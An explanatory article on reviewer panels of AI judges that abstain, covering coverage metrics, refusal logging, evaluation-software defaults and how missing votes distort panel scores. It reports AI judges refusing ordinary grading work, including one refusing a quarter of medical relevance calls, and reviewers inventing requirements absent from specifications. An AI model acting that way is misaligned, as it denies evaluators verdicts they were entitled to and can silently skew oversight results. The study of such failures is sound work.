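# Abstention in AI verifier ensembles: reviewers that never give a verdict

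## Reviewer panels and what it means to abstain

An AI reviewer is an AI model that judges the output of AI models. It is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It receives an item (an answer, a proof, a code change) with instructions on what to check, and returns one of a few permitted judgements, such as "pass" or "reject". Researchers also call it a judge, grader or verifier. A panel, or verifier ensemble, consists of several reviewers that judge the same items and a rule that combines their judgements.

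A reviewer abstains when it declines to judge, either by refusing the task or by replying that it cannot decide. Abstaining on a few items may hardly matter. At the extreme, a reviewer reads every item and never gives a verdict.

### What people use reviewers for

Reviewer panels can be used to score benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare AI systems. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but it cannot mark a page of financial analysis. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft faced this problem in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, with questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They split the reference answers to 120 expert-level questions into 5,414 small claims. Three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each decide whether a system's answer states a given claim and return 1 or 0. The claim counts as met if at least two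 judges return 1. Grading one system once takes more than 16,000 votes. The voting rule includes no value for a judge that returns neither number.

Reviewers also choose between answers. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to one question, a verifier scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, 100 times. The first answer was right for 42.9% of the questions, and the most common answer was right for 45.5%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 82.8% of the questions, so a perfect reviewer would have scored about 37 percentage points higher than taking the most common answer.

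The third use is training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out the usual arrangement for questions with no checkable answer. A judge goes through a list of weighted criteria and marks each one True or False. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $z_k$ is the mark, the reward for the answer is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

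which is the weight of the criteria that the answer met, as a share of the total positive weight. In their experiments the model under training wrote eight answers to each question, and the training method pushed it toward the answers that earned more than the others. When all eight earn the same reward, the question teaches the model nothing. This has an odd consequence. Judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 gave better-trained models than True/False judges in 10 of 16 comparisons, though they were not consistently more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think the finer scores helped by breaking ties. For training, then, a reviewer has to be right reasonably often, and its output also has to differ between answers.

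### Why use several, and why different ones

Panels use several reviewers in the hope that they make different mistakes, so that a vote cancels some of them. In one encouraging case, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran more than 30 weak verifiers on the same science questions. Individually, the verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time. Their shared decision was right 91% of the time when 20 or more agreed and 48% of the time when they split evenly, so the amount of agreement helped indicate how reliable the decision was.

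Asking one model repeatedly provides little of the benefit of a panel. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 114 pairs of small hardware designs, each with one correct and one buggy design, shown one at a time. For three of the reviewers, Mahmud also collected five judgements per design and took the majority. This never improved accuracy and lowered it by at most 1.3 points, because all five votes were identical on 93% to 94% of designs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges give extra support to candidates from their own model family, even when no judge scores its own answers. Drawing a panel from several families at least dilutes this favouritism.

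It is less clear how much a mixed panel gains in practice. In Mahmud's test, the best trio from different companies reached 98.2% when picked in hindsight, but a trio picked by cross-validation (choosing on some designs and scoring on others) only matched the best single reviewer, at 97.4%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a more favorable view of panels of three or four models from different families, but notes that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. It favors a panel because one rarely knows beforehand which member is strongest. That seems to be the best argument for a panel, but it assumes that every member votes.

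### Verdicts and the two ways to get them wrong

A verdict is a usable judgement from the permitted set, here "pass" or "reject". *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) similarly defines a judge as returning "a label from a small fixed set".

Checking whether a verdict is right requires ground truth, meaning the item's correct label from a source other than the panel. Mahmud got these labels by simulating each design. An audit then found that six of the original 120 "buggy" designs worked the same as their correct twins, and those six accounted for half of all the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed. Zhang and colleagues instead used the majority vote of three stronger models, so their labels are only as good as those models.

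A false pass is a "pass" on a faulty item, and a false rejection is a "reject" on a good one. The two rates can differ widely. Eleven of Mahmud's 12 reviewers passed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but false rejections ranged from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Some reviewers had misapplied the rules of the hardware language, and others had invented requirements that weren't in the specification. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) documents invented requirements in reviews of ordinary software too, including rejections over style, speed or rounding that nobody had asked about.

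AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, found the opposite tendency. Fourteen models judged one another's feedback on 366 buggy student programs. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this when faulty items are rare. Given 90 good items and 10 faulty ones, a judge that passes 96% of good items and rejects 25% of faulty ones would be right on about 89 of the 100, but it would pass seven or eight of the faulty ones.

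### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a panel judges 100 items, 60 good and 40 faulty. Reviewers A, B and C vote on every item, and the majority decides.

| How many of A, B and C reject the item | Faulty items | Good items | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | 2 | reject |
| Exactly two | 12 | 3 | reject |
| Exactly one | 0 | 6 | pass |
| None | 8 | 49 | pass |
| Total | 40 | 60 | |

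The overlaps are symmetric, so the 12 faulty items with exactly two rejections split evenly, four to each pair of reviewers. Each reviewer belongs to two pairs, so A rejects 20 + 8 = 28 faulty items and, by the same reasoning, 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 good ones. A is right on 28 + 54 = 82 items, and so are B and C. The majority rejects 32 faulty items and 5 good ones, so it is right on 32 + 55 = 87.

So voting gains five items over any single member. It does nothing for the eight faulty items that all three reviewers pass.

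Now add reviewer D. It receives the same 100 items and abstains on every one.

### Coverage, and dividing by zero

Two numbers describe a reviewer that may abstain. Coverage is the share of items on which it gives a verdict. Selective accuracy is its accuracy over those items only. Both come from an older branch of machine learning, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers on item $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

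$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = 1 - \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

where $E$ is the average over items. The point of abstaining is to trade the first number for the second. Their image classifier was right on about 93.5% of a standard set of small photographs. When it abstained on roughly a fifth of them, its error on the rest fell below 1%.

In Mahmud's data, if two AI reviewers, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, give a joint verdict only when they agree, they cover 219 of 228 designs (96.1%) and are right on 217 of those (99.1%). Alone, they score 97.4% and 96.9%. The other nine designs go to simulation. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that once declined cases pass to another decision maker, what matters is the output of the whole system.

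Reviewer D's coverage is 0. Its selective accuracy is the number of right verdicts divided by the number of verdicts, which is 0/0 and so undefined. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines selective error only where coverage is above zero. There is also no limit to use as the missing value, because a reviewer that gives a single verdict has a selective accuracy of 100% if that verdict is right and 0% if it is wrong, and there is no reason to choose one figure over the other when the number of verdicts drops to zero.

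D's score depends heavily on how abstentions are counted. Mahmud counts an abstention as a wrong answer when computing accuracy, so D would score 0%. But Mahmud's false-pass rate is the share of all faulty items that a reviewer passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of all good items that it rejects. D never passes or rejects anything, so it would have a perfect 0% on both. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, remove abstentions from the denominator, so D would have no score at all.

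### Three reviewers that look cautious

Someone worried mainly about faulty work slipping through will look at false passes. D looks very safe by that measure, and so do two reviewers that behave very differently from it. The next table compares all three on the same 100 items. The selective reviewer, which is also a constructed example, gives verdicts on 25 faulty and 45 good items and makes two mistakes in each group.

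| Reviewer | Coverage | False passes | False rejections | Right verdicts | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (likewise B and C) | 100% | 12 | 6 | 82 | 82% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Abstains where unsure | 70% | 2 | 2 | 66 | 94% |
| D, abstains always | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

A reviewer that rejects everything can at least be detected by its false-rejection rate, which is 100%. Mahmud's weakest reviewers come fairly close to this. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of bugs and rejected 58.8% of correct designs. Its instructions allowed it to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, but in the main test neither it nor any of the other 11 models did. If those models were unsure, they rejected designs instead of abstaining. The false rejections were partly due to the form of the reply. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to trace the design's logic before giving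 its verdict, false rejections fell to 19.3%, though missed bugs rose to 8.8%.

A selective reviewer's abstentions depend on the item. Rao and Callison-Burch had five judges rate 25 chatbot dialogues on whether the chatbot recovered from its errors. The judges could answer that the criterion did not apply, and each did so on between 11 and 20 dialogues. One judge, a model called Jev, made 27 of its 28 abstentions on just three of the study's 35 graded-scale criteria. Its abstentions roughly matched those of people. It abstained on all seven dialogues where at least two of five human raters had also answered "not applicable", but on only three of the ten where none had. This pattern is desirable, but it did not make Jev's verdicts trustworthy. On the eight dialogues where it did not abstain, Jev answered "No" and the labels contradicted it every time, possibly because those labels came mostly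 from raters who had seen an error to recover from.

D abstains whether an item is good or faulty, so its abstentions carry no information about any item. In that respect D resembles the reviewer that rejects everything, except that an audit would find no wrong verdicts from D.

In the documented cases of abstention, reviewers withhold a verdict on only some items, and total abstention is the extreme case. The nearest example to it comes from *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese language model. The judge, Anthropic's Claude, refused to score two of the six safety questions in a test set, whatever the candidate model had answered. On those two questions it behaved exactly like D. It scored the other four, and the published average for the category was calculated from those four with no indication that two were missing.

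## Recording why a verdict is missing

The Manacá average gave no sign that a third of the scores behind it were missing. An average of a reviewer's scores can't show whether the reviewer refused, could not decide or never received the question. Finding that out requires a log of the individual calls that records these cases separately.

### From one reply to one number

To get reviewer D's verdict on one of the 100 items, a program sends the item and the instructions to the provider, the company that hosts D's model. Sometimes no reply comes back, because the network fails, the server is too busy or the account has run out of money. While Bellibatlu and colleagues were collecting data for *JudgeSense*, their credit ran out on one task after 44 of 260 rows for one judge and 170 of 260 for another.

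A reply consists of text and a short code that gives the reason the model stopped writing. Most codes mean that the reply ended normally. A code can also mark a refusal, usually with empty text. But a model can also refuse in ordinary prose under a normal code, and then only the text shows the refusal.

Next, the program searches the text for a verdict, such as "pass" or "reject", or a declaration of uncertainty, such as "cannot determine". If it finds neither, the reply is malformed. Refusals in prose and replies that hit the length limit too early also end up in this group unless someone looks for them. Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed every judge 1,024 tokens (word fragments), partly because a judge that starts with a preamble can use up a tight limit before it reaches its verdict.

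Finally, the program turns the outcome into a number, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. No number naturally represents a missing verdict, so the program has to leave the verdict out or make up a number for it. Suppose 60 of 100 items are good, and a reviewer abstains on 20 of the good ones and judges the other 80 items correctly. Leaving out the missing verdicts gives 40 passes out of 80, or 50%. Counting them as zeros gives 40 out of 100, or 40%.

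A reviewer can declare uncertainty in a readable way only if its instructions offer that answer. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran Jev in a form that asked only for a level on the scale, without the "not applicable" option. A log of those runs would show no abstentions, however unsure Jev was.

In a batch, a missing verdict can also shift the later verdicts onto the wrong items. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran some judges through an agent harness (software that sits between the user and the model) that sent 50 items at a time. To avoid this shift, they rejected and resent one batch that came back eight items short.

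### What evaluation software does by default

In Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an answer counts as incorrect if the model under test gives it in the wrong format. If the grading model's reply contains no readable grade, the built-in graders instead mark the item as unscored, as UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains. The score is then NaN ("not a number") with the reason "grader_failed", and the average skips it. Inspect does not ask the grading model again.

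UK AISI gives an example with four items. The grader marks one answer correct and one incorrect, scoring the third produces an error, and the grader's reply on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, with two scored items and one unscored. The third item appears in neither count, only in its own record.

Users can also write their own scoring code, but by default Inspect then converts its "no answer" code to 0.0, according to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*. It does the same to any word it doesn't recognise, unless the user supplies a conversion rule. A scorer that returns "cannot determine" would therefore give the model under test a zero.

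| What happens | What Inspect records by default | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in grader's reply has no readable grade | NaN, with the reason "grader_failed" | Skips the item and counts it as unscored |
| The call to the grader fails and the error reaches the scorer | An error on the item | The run stops; if the user has told it to continue, the average skips the item |
| Custom code returns "no answer" | 0.0 | Counts the item as wrong |
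| Custom code returns an unknown word, such as "cannot determine" | 0.0 | Counts the item as wrong |
| Custom code returns nothing | No score | Skips the item and does not count it as unscored |

Even Inspect's careful default loses information about why a verdict is missing. Its standard list of reasons includes "refusal", but only for the model under test. If the grader refuses, can't decide or writes nonsense, the recorded reason is always "grader_failed". The built-in graders keep the grader's reply, so an auditor can sort the cases later, at least when the reply contains text. The reason field also accepts custom entries.

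Averaging repeated runs can also hide missing verdicts. Inspect can run each item several times and average the results before it counts unscored items. If an item runs twice and the grader marks the answer correct once but gives no readable grade the other time, the item scores 1.0 and is not counted as unscored. A grader that failed on half of its calls could therefore appear to have full coverage, although the scores for the individual runs would still show which verdicts were missing.

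Some missing verdicts may even be recorded as real ones. UK AISI's *Model Grading* says that Inspect's built-in graders use the last grade in the reply, written as "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, so that a grade planted in the answer under review isn't used. But a grader might refuse by writing that it won't choose between "GRADE: C" and "GRADE: I", and Inspect would presumably record that as "incorrect". A letter that isn't among the options is safer because, with the default instructions, it leaves the item unscored, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* specifies.

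By default, a grade from an Inspect panel wins only if more than half of the graders return it. A grader with no readable grade casts no vote but still counts toward the size of the panel. If no grade wins, the item stays unscored, and the individual votes remain in the log. Users can still choose the older rule, under which the most common grade wins and the order of the graders breaks ties.

Other software treats individual failures similarly. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* test sends harmful requests to an AI agent and has a judge mark each response as safe (1) or unsafe (0). The judge also has to read the harmful request, and DataRobot's own content filter sometimes blocks the call to the judge. DataRobot marks these cases inconclusive rather than 0, which would record the agent as unsafe because of a filter on the judge's side. In their rubric study, which ran on the open-source framework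 AutoRubric, Rao and Callison-Burch removed both failed calls and abstentions from the denominators. This is fair to the judges, but it means different tables in the study cover different sets of judgements.

When every result is missing, skipping them can remove all evidence that they are missing. Meridian Labs (2026) changed Scout, a tool that scans the transcripts of AI evaluations, so that it filters out any metric with the value NaN, which occurs when all the results are errors. This makes the display tidier, but if D's abstentions reached such a tool as errors, the display would omit D, and only readers who already knew about D would notice.

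### Refusals and unreadable replies in JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues had to settle these questions in order to measure something else, namely whether judges change their verdicts when the instructions change only in wording. They tested 25 judges on 880 items. Their score for a judge $j$ is

$$\text{JSS}(j) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,\,p') \in P} \delta\big(j(p),\, j(p')\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of prompt pairs that ask the same thing in different words, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they differ. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1.0, whether or not its verdicts are right. They also sent each prompt a second time unchanged, to find out how often a judge disagrees with itself for no reason at all.

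Every call ends in a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. A reply counts as a refusal only if the provider flags it as declined. Malformed output is a completed reply that the program cannot match to any label, and the log keeps its text. A reply that declines in prose carries no flag, so it counts as malformed.

Providers use different flags for refusals. Anthropic uses "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A program that checks for only one of these flags would misclassify the other providers' refusals and report their refusal rates as zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore keep all the accepted flags in one list and save the original flag with every call.

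A malformed reply counts as a disagreement between the two wordings, because the model did complete an answer. A refusal removes the pair from the calculation, because there is no judgement to compare. Treating "refused" as another label would give a perfect score to a judge that refused everything, since it would match itself on every pair.

Reviewer D's score depends on how the program records its refusals. Suppose D receives the 100 items in two wordings and refuses all 200 calls. If the program counts "refused" as a label, every pair matches and D scores 100/100, or 1.0. If the provider flags the refusals and the program removes them, no pairs remain and the score is 0/0, which is undefined. If D refuses in prose and the program records its replies as malformed, it counts every pair as a disagreement and D scores 0.

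The rule for malformed replies is debatable. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn for other reasons, left unreadable replies out of the score. Counting them as disagreements stops a judge from raising its score by writing nonsense on hard items, but the score then doesn't distinguish formatting errors from changed verdicts.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, show why the categories matter. In one task, a judge sees a search query about COVID-19 and two passages and picks the more relevant passage. Human assessors had graded one passage as fully relevant and rejected the other. Each judge received 1,000 calls, not counting repeats, which covered 250 items in two passage orders and two wordings. Sonnet's calls ended as follows.

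| Outcome | Calls | Share of all 1,000 calls | Share of the 751 calls it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 583 | 58.3% | 77.6% |
| Refusal | 249 | 24.9% | |
| Malformed | 168 | 16.8% | 22.4% |

Counting refusals as malformed replies would suggest that Sonnet failed to follow the format in 41.7% of calls. The true rate was 22.4% of the calls it attempted. That is still high, but the larger problem was that Sonnet refused a quarter of the calls. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of calls and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, so the medical subject alone can't explain the refusals.

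The two failures also seem to have had different causes. Sonnet's malformed replies depended heavily on the wording, making up 32.7% of attempted calls under one wording of each pair and 12.2% under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that two of the task's five instruction templates did not require a one-letter answer. The refusals depended mostly on the item. A stricter instruction could probably prevent many of the malformed replies, but the refusals would need a different remedy, perhaps a different reviewer.

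To measure how often a change of wording decides whether a judge answers, Bellibatlu and colleagues define a refusal discordance rate, the share of pairs in which the judge refused exactly one of the two wordings. Their counts imply a rate of 2.2% for Sonnet, or 11 of 500 pairs. Sonnet's 249 refusals left 130 pairs without a usable comparison, so it must have refused both wordings in 119 of them and only one in the other 11. Some of those 11 may be due to chance, since a model can also change its behavior between two identical calls.

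When refusals are removed, each judge is scored only on the items it agreed to judge, so judges may be scored on different items. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked whether this distorted the comparison between the three Claude models by recalculating the effect of rewording on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The estimates changed by at most 0.008, so the difference in items does not explain the differences between the models.

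That check is reassuring about the comparison, but it doesn't show what verdicts Sonnet would have given on the items it refused. Its score would have been 0.486 if its verdicts had differed between wordings in all 130 pairs, and 0.746 if they had matched in all of them. Without assumptions about the refused items, the score could be anywhere in that range. The range is 0.26 wide because 130 of the 500 pairs had a refusal. When given an identical prompt again, Sonnet also gave the same verdict only 78.9% of the time, the lowest figure for any judge on this task. Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that Sonnet's result on the task was not evidence about wording and left it out of their comparisons of judges and tasks.

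They also warn that refusals tend to occur on sensitive topics. An evaluation that drops refusals without reporting them would look complete but omit part of the subject it was meant to cover.

### How close reviewers have come to total abstention

No documented case of a reviewer abstaining on every item has turned up. The closest, by share of verdicts lost, is an odd case in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often AI models refuse questions about biological research. Three AI judges sorted each reply into one of five categories, from full compliance to direct refusal. The fifth category, "non_responsive", was for replies that did not really respond.

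In a follow-up test, Weidener and colleagues replaced two of the three judges because the usual ones were unavailable. One replacement, Writer's Palmyra X5, labeled 1,335 of 2,298 replies (58.1%) "non_responsive", while the other two judges gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same replies. The researchers read the affected replies and found substantial text, including long technical answers, so the judge's own failures had been recorded under a permitted label.

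This was worse than ordinary abstention because the scoring rule counted "non_responsive" as a refusal by the model under test, so the judge's failures raised the refusal rates of the models it was judging. The tie rule made the problem worse because the most restrictive label won when all three judges disagreed, and "non_responsive" ranked as the most restrictive. Weidener and colleagues noticed the imbalance, stopped counting the label as a refusal in that test and published the data for both versions. A simple precaution would be to use separate labels for an empty answer and for a reviewer that returned no verdict.

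Blanket refusal does occur in models that do work other than reviewing. Weidener and colleagues cite ABLE, a test of AI agents on protein design, in which three of six leading models refused every task. A reviewer reading the same material might well do the same, but this is a guess. It is also hard to know how much the lack of a documented case among reviewers means, because a reviewer with no verdicts may leave only a blank in the results, which researchers have little reason to publish.

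### What to log for each call

The provider's refusal flag is the most useful field, but it can be lost before it reaches the log. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists fixes in October 2026 that made xAI's Grok models and Meta's Muse models report refusals when users reached them through a LiteLLM proxy, a program that passes requests on to many providers. A log made through that proxy before the fixes could have shown few or no flagged refusals from those models, even if they had refused often. The whole route is worth testing with a prompt that the model is known to refuse.

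The same changelog mentions refusal fallbacks, in which a different model serves a request after the original model refuses it. Inspect had to correct its cost figures to account for them. In a panel, fallbacks can also hide abstentions. If another model answers whenever reviewer D refuses, the log may show a full set of verdicts from D even though D gave none. The log therefore needs to name the model that replied.

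After an error, Inspect can rerun the whole item, including asking the model under test for a new answer. The reviewer may then judge a different answer from the one on which its call failed.

A log that allows for all of this would keep the following fields for each call.

| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Item identifier and a fingerprint of the exact text | Whether all the reviewers judged the same thing, even after a retry or in a batch |
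| Instructions and permitted answers | Whether the reviewer could declare uncertainty |
| Model requested and model that replied | Whether a fallback model gave the verdict |
| Temperature and length limit | Whether the settings could have cut the reply short or made it vary |
| Attempt number, request identifier and any error code | Whether a reply ever arrived |
| Stop code, exactly as the provider sent it | Whether the provider flagged a refusal |
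| Full text of the reply | Whether an unreadable reply was a refusal in prose |
| Verdict, left empty if there is none | The score, with no invented zeros |
| Outcome | Which kind of missing verdict it was |
| Rule or person that assigned the outcome | Whether someone can repeat or correct the sorting |

The outcome field needs seven values: verdict, flagged refusal, refusal in prose, declared uncertainty, malformed output, failed call and call never made. If a run stops early, the calls it never made leave no replies to classify, so the program has to create a row for every planned call before it sends the first one.

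Each reviewer's seven counts should then add up to its number of planned calls. D's summary would show 100 planned calls and no verdicts, with the 100 missing verdicts broken down by cause.

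## How a missing vote changes the panel's score

Once the log shows that reviewer D gave no verdict on any of the 100 items, someone has to decide how the program should treat D's missing votes when it combines the results. In the worked example, this choice can lower the panel's accuracy from 87% to 40%, even though A, B and C vote as before.

### Counting votes

The table applies six rules to the same votes on 60 good and 40 faulty items.

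| Rule | Good items passed | Faulty items passed | Items without a result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the votes cast | 55 | 8 | 0 | 87% |
| A pass needs three of the four seats | 49 | 8 | 0 | 81% |
| A rejection needs three of the four seats | 58 | 20 | 0 | 78% |
| A pass needs all four seats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Either result needs three of the four seats | 49 | 8 | 21 | 87% of the 79 decided |
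| Any missing verdict cancels the item | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0/0 |

Under the first rule, D has no effect. The second rule counts passes, so D's missing vote has the same effect as a rejection, and an item passes only if A, B and C all pass it. The panel then loses the six good items that exactly one reviewer rejected, and accuracy falls to 81%. The third rule counts rejections, so the missing vote has the same effect as a pass, and an item is rejected only if A, B and C all reject it. This saves three good items but lets through 12 more faulty ones, so accuracy is 87 + 3 − 12 = 78%.

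If all four reviewers must pass an item, nothing passes. The panel rejects all 40 faulty items, so its false-pass rate is 0%, but it also rejects all 60 good ones.

The fifth rule, Inspect's default for panels, gives no result for the 21 items on which A, B and C disagreed. The panel's high accuracy on the other 79 items (69/79, or 87%) hides this loss. The share of items that pass rises from 63% under the first rule to 57/79, or 72%, so the system under test looks nine points better than it did before D joined.

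*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses the sixth rule to label whether patients qualify for clinical trials. It collects five votes from prompts that state the same policy in different styles. Three votes for "eligible" make a patient eligible, but if any of the five outputs is indecisive, unreadable or lost to an error, the label is "undefined". This stops an abstention from turning into a rejection, but it can leave many items without a label. If each of five reviewers abstained independently on 5% of items, about 23% of items would have no label, and if D were one of the five, no item would have one.

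Ordinary majority voting has the opposite problem, because it can outvote a reviewer who has doubts. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or conflicts. Panels of three sometimes picked a side when the evidence conflicted, and in almost half of these errors, one judge had answered "conflicting" but was outvoted. Letting a single "conflicting" answer block the decision raised the share of conflicting cases the panel recognised from 77% to 89%, but cut accuracy on clear cases from 78% to 67%. Under this rule, a reviewer that always answered "conflicting" would have blocked a decision on every claim.

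The 87% in the first row also depends on D being an extra member. If C stops voting instead, only A and B are left. They agree on 86 items and split on 14, of which eight are faulty and six are good. Accuracy is 83% if ties count as rejections and 81% if they count as passes. A alone scores 82%, so the panel has lost nearly all the benefit of voting.

A lost vote matters only where the other votes are close. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one vote on a seven-judge panel with the result of a separate verification procedure. This changed no decisions where at least five judges agreed, but it raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on 4–3 votes. The number of missing verdicts on closely divided items is therefore a better guide to the damage than the total number missing.

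### Averaging scores

Many panels report an average instead of a vote. A, B and C each pass 66 of the 100 items, so their mean pass score is 66%. In fact, 60% of the items are good, so the three are slightly lenient. With D on the panel, the mean depends on the number the program records for an abstention.

| Treatment of D's abstentions | Calculation | Mean pass score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 198/3 | 66% |
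| Code them as fails (0) | (198 + 0)/4 | 49.5% |
| Code them as one half | (198 + 50)/4 | 62% |
| Code them as passes (1) | (198 + 100)/4 | 74.5% |

One half seems a fair value for a reviewer that takes no side, and 62% is the closest of the four figures to the truth. But it is closer only by accident. If $N$ reviewers vote with a mean of $m$, and the program codes the abstentions of one more reviewer as $c$, the mean shifts by

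$$\frac{c - m}{N + 1}$$

This formula doesn't include the true share of good items. Here the shift is (0.50 − 0.66)/4, or minus four percentage points, and it brings the mean closer to the true 60% because A, B and C happen to be too lenient. If they had passed only 54% of the same items, coding D as one half would have moved the mean to 53%, further from 60%.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, derive a more general formula. Suppose that reviewer $i$ fails on a share $\alpha_i$ of items and that its recorded score on those items averages $\mu_i$. If the reviewers are otherwise unbiased and the right score is $y^*$, the average of $N$ reviewers is off by

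$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \alpha_i(\mu_i - y^*)$$

Acharya and colleagues point out that a program may turn refusals and malformed replies into a fixed value such as 0, so that each failure counts as a very low score in the average. In their tests, 13 open-weight judges gave replies that the program could not read an average of 0.59% of the time on one set of chatbot answers and 3.38% on another. The smallest judge's rate reached 33% on some of the second set.

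D is the limiting case of Acharya and colleagues' formula, with $\alpha = 1$ and, if the program codes abstentions as fails, $\mu = 0$. On a fixed scale from 0 to $K$, a single D can shift the mean of a panel of $N$ judges by at most $K/N$, so a larger panel dilutes the bias. Acharya and colleagues call the bias unbounded for any panel size because a failing judge in their model can return any number.

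Their remedy is to replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reviewers' scores. When each reviewer gives only one score, this is the ordinary median. Suppose three reviewers give an answer 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the program records D's abstention as 0. The mean falls from 4 to 3, while the median falls from 4 to 3.5. Leaving D out keeps both at 4. A robust average is most useful against failures that nobody can identify, but abstentions can be identified from a good log.

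### Comparing two systems

Suppose the panel also judges a second system, to which A, B and C give a mean of 58%, eight points below the first. If D abstains on everything and the program codes each abstention as a fail, the means become 49.5% and 43.5%, and the gap narrows to six points. Coding abstentions as any other constant would also give a gap of six points, because the constant adds the same amount to both means. The gap shrinks by a quarter, D's share of the seats, but the first system always stays ahead.

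So total abstention distorts the scores but leaves the ranking intact. The first system scored 66% before D joined and 49.5% afterwards, so a developer comparing the two scores would see a steep decline even though the system had not changed.

Abstention is more dangerous when it depends on the system. Suppose D refuses every item from the first system but judges the second as the other reviewers do. With refusals coded as fails, the first system scores 49.5% and the second 58%, so the order reverses. Refusing about half of the first system's items would be enough to reverse it, if D chose them without regard to quality and otherwise voted like the others. Leaving refusals out of the average is safer, but it can also reverse the order. If D instead passes 95% of the second system's items, that system's mean rises to 67.25%, above the first system's 66%, which comes only from the three stricter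 reviewers.

Real refusals can be very selective. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), all policy refusals were on two items about veterinary matters. Only judges from Anthropic's Opus family refused, while judges from OpenAI's GPT family scored the same material. A judge that refuses because of the question will probably refuse every system's answer, leaving the ranking unchanged. But if it refuses because of details in the answer, the system that gives more detail may lose more verdicts.

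Some panels deliberately make abstention depend on the system being judged. In *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, judges do not score systems from their own vendor. Systems with three judges receive the median score, and systems with only two receive the mean. If three judges give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 but the mean is 0.67. On two of the benchmark's measures, more than half of the three-judge scores would move by more than 0.05 if the benchmark used the mean throughout. Recusal is a sensible guard against favouritism, but a small difference between two systems may partly reflect the different ways of averaging.

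### Fourteen reviewers in Singapore

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a National University of Singapore study in which 14 models judged one another's feedback on student programs, shows how missing verdicts can affect a real vote. The researchers wanted to estimate each model's precision, the share of its comments that are valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found precisions between 86.5% and 95.4%. Jain and colleagues rated each voting rule by its largest error across these six models.

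The judges had to repeat each comment and its line number along with their verdict. In about 18,000 of 193,000 cases (9.7%), the program could not match the reply to a comment and a label. Some judges changed the wording of the comment or wrote "line 3" instead of "3", and others invented labels such as "partially valid". Most of these replies were just malformed, though "partially valid" may show a judge declining to choose. Jain and colleagues reduced the missing share to 3.5% by using approximate matching.

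| Rule | Largest error with 9.7% missing | Largest error with 3.5% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Valid if at least 8 of 14 judges say "valid" | 14.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges say "invalid" | 4.4 points, on held-out models | 2.8 points |

A missing verdict counts against the comment under the first rule, which counts passes, and in its favour under the second, which counts rejections. Because more than 90% of the comments were valid, counting missing verdicts in their favour was usually right. If most had been invalid, it would probably have been the harmful choice. Jain and colleagues also tried requiring 10 of 14 judges to say "valid". If every judge gave a verdict, this would be nearly equivalent to the four-vote rule (11 of 14 would be exactly equivalent), but it did worse because missing verdicts again counted as "invalid".

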